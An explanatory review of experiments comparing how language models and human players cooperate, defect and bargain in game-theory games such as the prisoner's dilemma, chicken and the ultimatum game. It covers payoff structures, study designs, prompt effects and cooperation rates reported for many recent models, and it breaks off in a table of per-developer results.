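# How Language Models and People Cooperate, Defect and Bargain in Adversarial Games

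## The games and the players

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have used its simplest games since the 1950s to study conflict. Two people learn the rules and the reward for each pair of choices, each makes a choice, and the experimenter pays them accordingly. Researchers now run the same games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the models' choices with people's.

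An adversarial game is one in which the players' interests conflict, wholly or partly, so each can lose because of the other's choice. In zero-sum games such as chess and Go, the conflict is total because one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixed-motive game is an adversarial game in which the players also share an interest, so both can gain by cooperating. For example, two firms in a price war each want the other's customers, but both would earn more if prices stayed up. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* points out that the most ruthless or the cleverest player does not necessarily come out ahead in games that are not zero-sum.

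### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known mixed-motive game dates from 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later formalised it, according to Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The usual points are these:

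| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. The same is true for B, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

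Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting. Besides ranking the four payoffs, many researchers require that two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. The usual payoffs meet this condition because taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, less than the 3 from cooperating.

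The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the option that benefits both players if both take it. It should be zero for purely self-interested players in a single round.

### Repetition, and a known last round

Repeating the game changes a player's incentives, because the other player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose each round has a fixed chance *p* of being followed by another, and B plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. If A always cooperates, A expects 3/(1 − *p*) points. If A defects from the start, A gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating gives A the higher total when *p* is above one half. At a 90 per cent chance of another round, A expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting,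 so a selfish player has good reason to cooperate.

Grim trigger never cooperates again once the other player defects. Tit-for-tat is milder. It starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Charness and colleagues recount that Anatol Rapoport introduced it in tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, where it was the most successful strategy.

Permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. People's choices depend heavily on practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments with 2,415 participants and estimated how often people cooperate in the opening round under one set of payoffs. In people's first repeated game, the rate was 49 per cent when the chance of another round was about 10 per cent,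 and 62 per cent when it was about 90 per cent. By the fifteenth game, the first rate had fallen to 20 per cent and the second had risen to 81 per cent.

All this depends on the players not knowing which round is last. If both know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, each does better by defecting in round ten, because no rounds follow it. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine can't secure cooperation in round ten, and they should defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it. Reasoning from a known last round back to the first is called backward induction, and here it predicts that both players will defect in every round.

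People do not play that way, and a formula in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) suggests why. It gives the lowest probability a player must assign to the other playing grim trigger for grim trigger to score as well, on average, as constant defection. For ten rounds with the usual points, that probability is 1 in 17. A grim trigger player who meets a constant defector scores only one point less over the whole game than by always defecting, while two grim trigger players earn 30 points each. With only two rounds, the player must be certain that the other is playing grim trigger.

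Practice moves people part of the way towards the prediction. In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 such games in a row. Most came to use what the paper calls threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the other does, up to some chosen round, and then defects. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round five is to defect from round four, so cooperation breaks down earlier as players learn, though the change is slow. In the eight-round version with the milder temptation, opening-round cooperation rose from 80 per cent in the first fifteen games to 88 per cent in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 per cent to 3.

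### Four other games

Two other standard games come from reordering the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the two lowest payoffs gives chicken, and swapping the two highest gives the stag hunt.

| Points for A when | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| both defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |

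In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A crash is the worst result for both, so a driver who knows the other will go straight does best to swerve. A driver can therefore gain by removing the steering wheel in full view of the other. *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics* connects this example with Cold War plans for automatic nuclear retaliation.

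In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both do best if they hunt the stag together, and neither gains by deserting the other. But a hunter who doubts that the other will show up does better by hunting a hare, so distrust alone can prevent cooperation.

The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. If four players share a pot that doubles, each dollar a player pays in becomes two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to that player.

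In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) offers a way to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In Henrich's (2000) example, the players divide $20 in whole dollars. A proposer who expects the responder to care only about money should offer $1, and such a responder should accept it.

### A language model as a player

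A large language model takes in and produces text, so the game has to be described to it in words. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, describes a typical setup. A program writes a prompt with three parts: the rules, including the payoffs and the number of rounds; the history of every round so far; and a request for a choice. The options are labelled with neutral letters such as J and F. The program reads the choice from the model's reply, calculates the points, adds the round to the history and sends back the longer prompt. The model relies on this written history where a person would rely on memory. Affonso used this setup to run 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, with no human players. The models ranged from GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

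Human participants usually play for cash. Charness and colleagues paid theirs about $11 on average for 40 minutes. A model's points exist only as text in the prompt, and it gains or loses nothing when the game ends.

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. It picks each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) chose settings known to give fairly steady answers and put every decision to each model 50 times. Their models, all from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B; the study had no human players of its own. Four of the five cooperated in the opening round all 50 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. When the prompt described a previous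 round in which GPT-5 had defected against a cooperator, GPT-5 cooperated 27 times out of 50. A model's cooperation rate is therefore the share of repeated trials in which it cooperates, and a single answer is weak evidence of what it usually does.

A model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time may not have a preference for cooperation. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues left the payoffs alone and added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which had opened with cooperation every time or nearly so, switched to almost constant defection. The original prompt had explained how players earn points but had not given the model an aim. The models may have cooperated because they guessed that the request called for it, and then defected because they were following the new instruction, neither of which requires a lasting preference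 for cooperating or winning.

Any tendencies a model has come from its training, which has two stages. The developer first trains the model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing that includes decades of published work on these games. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model follows instructions, reasons and behaves. In one common form, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Affonso suspects that differences in post-training explain why models from different companies cooperate at such different rates, but grants that comparing finished models cannot establish the cause. The study also found large shifts between successive models from the same company. A result therefore applies to a particular version of a model under a particular prompt, and the next release may behave differently.

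### What people do in the same games

Researchers compare a model's play with human behaviour, called the human baseline. They often use three baseline figures, each less certain than it appears.

Affonso gives a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, citing Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), an analysis of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. The rate varies widely with the payoffs, even where defection dominates. Charness and colleagues had 348 people make one choice each and changed only the reward for mutual cooperation. The cooperation rate was 23 per cent when the reward was $3 each, 34 per cent at $4, 51 per cent at $5 and 60 per cent at $6. The average also combines different kinds of game. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Gächter, Lee and colleagues re-examined the 73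 games that Mengel had used to analyse one-shot play. Only 36 met both standard conditions, which are that the payoffs rank in the required order and that mutual cooperation pays more than taking turns to defect.

In their own experiments, Gächter and colleagues tested eight versions of the game. The one with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20 is closest in proportion to the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that version 38 per cent of British students cooperated, almost exactly the benchmark of 37 per cent. Among online workers the rate was 40 per cent for those who played all eight versions and 53 per cent for those who played only one. So 37 per cent is a fair figure for students at these payoffs but probably too low for the wider public. It is also an average over people who behave differently. Across the eight games, a quarter of the students always defected, 8 per cent always cooperated and the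 rest switched, whereas a model's rate of 37 per cent would come from asking one player many times.

Affonso gives a human cooperation rate of 10 to 20 per cent for the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. That fits people with little practice, though it may be low. In the five earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues re-analysed, last-round cooperation ran from 10 to 37 per cent in the first game people played and from 0 to 27 per cent in their last. In their own experiment it averaged 8 per cent over the first fifteen games and under 4 per cent after that. It is debatable whether a model should be compared with beginners or with experienced players. A model starts each new game with an empty history, as a beginner does, but unlike most beginners it has read the literature on the game.

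The figure for the ultimatum game is the most reliable. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40 per cent of the sum on average. Responders rejected 16 per cent of offers, giving up money to do so. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected offers less often. Henrich reports that average offers in industrial societies are between 40 and 50 per cent, and that an even split is the most common offer.

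## How models are compared with people, and what the prompt decides

The people who produced a human cooperation rate of 37 per cent may have read different instructions from the model's and played for different payoffs. Researchers compare models with people in four ways, some of which allow more of these differences than others.

### Four designs

The easiest way to compare models with people is to check a model's results against figures from older studies. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through five games without human players. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models opened with contributions close enough to people's to pass a statistical test of equivalence. None matched what people contribute by the end, and none cooperated at a human rate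 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This method can show that a model's behaviour is far from anything people have done, but it explains the gap poorly because a published average pools experiments with different payoffs, which strongly affect how often people cooperate.

A stricter comparison puts the model through the protocol of a single past experiment. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did this with six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their human figures for the prisoner's dilemma come from an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005. Some participants knew that the game would last exactly one round, and others knew that the chance of a second round was zero, which amounts to the same thing. People cooperated 10 per cent of the time in one version and 9 per cent in the other.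 The six models together cooperated 16 per cent of the time when the prompt specified one round and 33 per cent when it gave a zero chance of another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 38 per cent to 100 per cent. Comparing the models with a single published average could not have exposed this difference between the two conditions.

Experiments repeated with models seldom copy the human protocol exactly. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used figures from a 2022 experiment in which people cooperated 56 per cent of the time over 100 rounds with the same partner, but only 28.5 per cent when partners changed. None of the five small open models tested (Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B) showed a drop of that size, and Phi cooperated more when partners changed (50 per cent) than with the same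 partner (28 per cent). However, in the changing-partner version each model played against an agent without memory, unlike the human participants, so the different result may come from the models or from the altered rules.

Recruiting people for the same study removes more of these differences. People and models then play separately under the same rules and payoffs, and the researchers can change the conditions for both groups at once. A model released before the experiment can't have been trained on its human results, whereas it may have been trained on those of older studies. The groups still differ in pay, memory and practice, and the study costs as much as an ordinary experiment. Zheng and colleagues call their experiments parallel but take their human results from earlier work, so a paper's description of its method may not show where its human data come from.

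In joint play, people and models play the same game with each other. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and other models play repeated games with one another, with programmed strategies and with people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and poorly in games where both players have to settle on the same option. Only joint play can show how people respond to a model. But each score depends on both players, so a model may earn a lot because it played with generous people.

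### Fifty answers from one model

Pal and colleagues asked a model to make each decision 50 times. If all 50 answers agree, the model very probably gives that answer at least 94 per cent of the time, because at any lower rate 50 identical answers would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This shows how consistent one model is under one prompt, but not how much a group of people would vary.

Fifty people differ from one another in lasting ways, as Gächter and colleagues' students did, whereas fifty answers from a model differ only because the program draws each one at random from the same probabilities. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even", found that the model gave the highest possible rating in every trial with "only", while people's ratings varied. Raising the temperature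 added little variation. A higher temperature spreads out the probabilities that a model already has, but if nearly all the probability is on one answer, the model will still usually give that answer.

This causes two statistical problems. First, when answers are identical, they have no spread, so researchers can't calculate the size of an effect. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, for example, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) examines this problem. Second, a standard significance test treats 50 answers as if they came from 50 independent people, so the margin of error is far too small for any claim about people, or about models in general.

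### Recall and reasoning

Textbooks, papers and websites discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may recognise the game and reproduce a familiar answer without working through the payoffs. Giving the options neutral labels may not prevent this. Pal and colleagues called the options L and R, but their main experiment kept the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so a model might recognise the game from the numbers alone.

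Bin Tareaf tested whether models were recalling the well-known answer by changing the games so that it was no longer the best choice. In the altered ultimatum game, the responder gets 40 of the 100 points after a rejection instead of nothing, and so earns more by rejecting any offer below 40 and accepting any offer above it. Each model received a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, each repeated twenty times. A model that works from the payoffs should switch from rejecting to accepting at 40.

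Only one of the twelve models moved its threshold all the way, and it was the only one its developer had trained specifically to reason. Two others moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had one. Another developed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and then put it where people usually do. All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result may not hold for the leading models.

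Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models don't play the repeated prisoner's dilemma purely from recall. In their tournaments, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played in very different styles, although all were presumably trained on the same literature. This shows that the models weren't all reproducing the same memorized strategy, but not that they were reasoning, since differences in training could also lead them to reproduce different parts of that literature.

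### An average that matches

An average across models can match the human figure by accident. When Zheng and colleagues set the chance of another round at 75 per cent, people and models both cooperated 38 per cent of the time. The models' figure averaged rates as far apart as 99 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a harder case, in which a single model comes close to the human average. They repeated a large human experiment with models in place of the participants and recruited no new people. In each round, every player in a network chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all of that player's neighbours. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 when defecting against a cooperator,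 and nothing otherwise. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other was irregular, with 604 players who had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In control versions, the neighbours changed every round.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the grid and got very different levels of cooperation. They kept Llama 4 for the main analysis because it matched people most closely. Its match on the grid is therefore partly due to this selection, and the other three conditions are a fairer test. The table gives the average cooperation rate in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation of the individual players' rates.

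| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The models' averages were within 4 to 9 points of people's, and their cooperation also fell early and then levelled off. But in three of the four conditions, the copies of Llama 4 were far more alike than the human players. Giving the copies random temperatures, describing them as students or assigning them a gender made little difference.

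Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also imagined a population in which every player cooperates at random, with a probability equal to the human average. In two of the four conditions, this random population matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

People and Llama 4 also followed different decision rules. In the human data, the probability of cooperating followed a roughly straight line as the share of cooperating neighbours rose, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. Llama 4's responses were often steeper and did not follow a straight line. On the grid, its slope after defecting had the opposite sign from the human slope. After cooperating, its probability of cooperating again differed from the human figure by 39 percentage points on average. Replacing a fifth of the models with random players reduced that difference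 to 25 points.

Populations with the same average cooperation rate but different rules can respond differently when conditions change. In the human experiment, average cooperation was lower with changing neighbours on both networks. Llama 4 also cooperated less with changing neighbours on the grid, but it cooperated more with them on the irregular network. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar reversal in older models, after running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through an earlier human experiment on ring-shaped networks. People had cooperated more with fixed neighbours, while GPT-4 cooperated more when it met other players at random.

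How closely a model must match people depends on its purpose. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching the human average may be enough to forecast a group's overall behaviour in conditions close to the original experiment. To predict the effect of a new rule, payment or threat, a model must respond to changes as people do. Research on coercion needs such a model because it studies how a threat changes an opponent's choice.

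A model that imitates people poorly can still be useful if researchers measure its errors. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes statistical calibration, in which researchers collect some human answers alongside the model's and adjust for the discrepancy. Under stated assumptions, the adjusted estimates are valid and more precise than estimates from the human answers alone. Anyone who wants to know how an AI adviser will behave doesn't need it to match people, because the model itself is the subject.

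### The parts of a prompt

A model learns about a particular game only from its prompt, so each part of the prompt is part of the experiment. Pal and colleagues tried to make theirs as neutral as possible. It first introduces the other player as "another agent", which suggests neither a rival nor a partner. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their models that the neighbours were human, and report that this substantially affected the results. Pal and colleagues' prompt then gives the length of the game as "several rounds". This rules out backward induction, which starts from a known last round. Affonso's prompt gives the exact number of rounds, so the model can use that reasoning.

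The options are labelled L and R because words such as "cooperate" and "defect" would carry a moral judgement and reveal the game's purpose. For the same reason, the network study uses green and brown, and Gao and Raffo's study uses blue and yellow.

The neutral prompt then states the payoffs, with one sentence for each pair of choices. Affonso also used sentences, because Akata and colleagues had found that results depend less on format with sentences than with a payoff table. The size of the payoffs may also matter, even though multiplying them all by the same amount leaves the game unchanged. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku and other models played a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards, and did worse when the penalties were a tenth as large.

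Pal and colleagues described only the previous round in their prompts. This let them present every possible previous round, including ones a model would never have reached in play, and work out the model's strategy from its answers. Gao and Raffo listed every round so far in their fixed-partner game, which is closer to what a person would remember but means that each model responds to a different history.

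The goal is the most delicate part of the prompt. The neutral prompt gives none, while the prompts in the network study and in Gao and Raffo's study instructed the model to maximise its own total. Gao and Raffo also told the model that it was a human being with limited ability to calculate, so their results partly measure how it imitates a person.

Finally, the prompt sets the format of the answer. Pal and colleagues asked for a single character and no explanation, which makes the answers easy to count but leaves no room for visible reasoning. Zheng and colleagues asked for a reason followed by a choice, while the prompt in the network study put the choice first. A model writes its text in order, so a reason that follows the choice can't have influenced it. Researchers also need a rule for unusable replies. Gao and Raffo repeated the question until they got a valid answer. The network study's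 program would have recorded cooperation after ten failures, though Llama 4 never triggered this rule.

### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues added nine sentences to their neutral prompt, one at a time, including the instruction to maximise points. For each one, they asked every model for its choice in the opening round and after each possible outcome of the previous round.

The table gives the nearest strategy in each case. Forgiver defects after the other player has exploited it and otherwise cooperates. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a choice that earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates even after the other player has defected.

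| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects, with some hesitation in round one | Defects, with some hesitation in round one |
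| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Grim trigger |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | Defects | Defects | Defects | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about winning" | Defects | Defects | Defects | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro" | Win-stay, lose-shift | Little change | Little change | Little change | Grim trigger |
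| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | Cooperates | Forgiver | Cooperates | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | Forgiver | Nearly always cooperates | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes" | Forgiver | Nearly always cooperates | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint" | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Forgiver |

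Some of these results show little more than models following instructions, as when a model defects after being told to exploit the other player. The sentence about maximising points tells us more, because it states the goal that economists assume a selfish player has, and that goal doesn't require constant defection. In a long game with no known end, the three models that switched to defection would earn about a third as much against copies of themselves as they would with grim trigger, the strategy Llama 3.3 70B chose.

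Comparisons with people also depend on the prompt. Cash payments give human participants a goal without any instruction, but researchers have not agreed on wording that does the same for a model. The same model may look more cooperative than people when the prompt states no goal, and less cooperative when the prompt tells it to maximise its points. Stated objectives also affect what models do in wargames.

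### Stories and numbers

The story that frames a game can change a model's choices even when it doesn't state a goal. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) compared how the story and the payoffs affected the choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. They ran each of the 20 combinations of five stories and four games 300 times per model, with no human players. The stories included an international summit, a business meeting and a chat between friends. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

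GPT-3.5 responded more to the story than to the payoffs, and often defected even in the prisoner's delight. GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs. It mostly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight, where mutual cooperation paid the top reward of 10, and mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where a player earned the top reward by defecting while the other cooperated. It thus treated chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players, much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is always the better choice. When the story was about friends, however, GPT-4 cooperated in every game regardless of the payoffs. Llama 2 responded to both the story and the payoffs, and in three of the stories it played each of the four games differently. In an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari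 call it discomforting that the models cooperated less in chicken than in the stag hunt, because chicken originated as a model of nuclear brinkmanship.

Adding numbers to the story can also change what newer models choose. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models play copies of themselves in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, again without human players. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must accept or refuse limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The text describes the four possible outcomes and ranks them as in the prisoner's dilemma, but gives no numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast refused them.

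Cobben and colleagues then added numerical payoffs to the stories. Across 14 models, the share of prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios that ended in the best joint result fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they gave the models only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium, in 91 per cent of 490 prisoner's dilemmas.

The effect of adding numbers varied widely across models. The share of best joint results fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

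Cobben and colleagues suggest that explicit payoffs prompt more self-interested reasoning. The story may also change the game. A model that reads about autonomous weapons may give weight to civilian deaths that the payoffs leave out, and the situation may then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Either way, a model's cooperation rate when it is given only the payoffs is a poor guide to its choices in a realistic scenario.

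### A similar opponent

Telling a model one fact about the other player can reverse its choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten answers for each decision and had no human players. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

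Six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its answers at 80 per cent similarity, but its cooperation rate fell to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

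Similarity between players can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the score *s* is the probability that the other player makes the same choice. With the usual points, a player expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting, so cooperation is better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models more often assumed that a player who does not make the same choice will defect. Under that assumption, defecting always earns 1 and cooperating still earns an expected 3*s*, so cooperation is better when *s* is above one third.

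This reasoning is controversial, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker and so kept defecting. The models that cooperated wrote mainly about their own gain and rarely about the welfare of both players, which suggests they cooperated more out of calculation than goodwill.

The models' responses were not always well reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar.

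These results matter for self-play because telling a model that it faces a copy of itself may change its choice. Cobben and colleagues found that even without that information, pairs of different models reached the best joint results less often than models in self-play, by 6 points on average.

### Checks on a result

A cooperation rate alone does not show whether a model was following a strategy or had misunderstood the rules, so Fontana, Pierri and Aiello tested whether their models understood the game. Another check is to use a game with an obvious answer. Cobben and colleagues included 28 scenarios in which the players' interests coincide, and every model found the best joint result in at least 96 per cent of them. GPT-3.5 failed this kind of check when it defected in the prisoner's delight. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* reports a similar failure by Claude 3.5 Haiku,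 which apparently tried to collect as many penalties as it could when playing in Vietnamese with very small penalties.

Shuffling the labels and their order tests whether a model responds to the content of the options. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, but changes in presentation altered behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes in content or set-up, such as a selfish persona or a moral description of the options, altered behaviour in 56 of 111.

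Shuffling the list of options also overturned one of Bin Tareaf's explanations. Groups of models had quickly agreed on a shared name from a list, apparently without negotiation. When each model saw the list in a different order, seven of the eight groups took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

Researchers can test the wording of the rest of the prompt by paraphrasing it. A result should stay the same when a rewording keeps the meaning and change when the meaning does. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reviews failures of both kinds. In some studies, minor format changes dramatically affected models' answers. In a study of moral judgement, people changed their ratings when a slight rewording altered the meaning, while models gave nearly the same ratings. Translation is a harder test. *Understanding LLM Agent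 Behaviours via Game Theory* reports that models with low penalties in English tended to have high ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Such sensitivity also lets researchers try prompts until a model's answers happen to match the human data, so they should choose the prompt before making the comparison.

Repeated sampling measures how much of a result is due to chance. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of their 15 models five more times on 278 scenarios. The overall rate of best joint results varied by only 1.6 percentage points, and 92 per cent of answers matched the model's majority choice. They could not repeat the test with Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because the providers had withdrawn both models.

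## Whether models cooperate more often than people

In 2023 researchers found that models cooperated more often than people. Newer models have since cooperated at rates from almost zero to above 70 per cent, so researchers now also have to explain why models differ so much from one another.

### The first comparisons

In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people in earlier laboratory experiments. It also favoured fairness more than people did in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Brookins and DeBacker ran the model in June 2023 but did not test people themselves, so the size of the gap depends on how closely their payoffs matched those in the earlier experiments. Charness and colleagues had raised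 the human cooperation rate from 23 to 60 per cent by changing one reward.

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger human baseline of 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same instructions and played each role 30 times. In the first round of a five-round prisoner's dilemma, 45 per cent of people cooperated, while GPT-3.5 cooperated 77 per cent of the time and GPT-4 92 per cent.

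In the test named in the title, a program draws one choice by the model and one by a person, and the choice that is more common among people wins. Across all the games, GPT-4 won more often than it lost. But in the prisoner's dilemma it won 4 per cent of the comparisons, lost 50 per cent and tied the rest, because most people defected and GPT-4 rarely did. The test favours typical choices, so a model that always picked the most common human action would never lose, even though no real group of people is so uniform.

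Mei and colleagues also found that the goal that best fitted the models' choices gave equal weight to the model's own payoff and its partner's. With the usual points, a player with this goal always cooperates, because cooperating raises the pair's total from 5 points to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other player defects. People also gave some weight to their partners' payoffs, but differed more from one another.

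### Twenty-five newer models

In 2026, Affonso tested 25 models newer than those in the two studies. The newer models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Developer | Cooperation rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3 |
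| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
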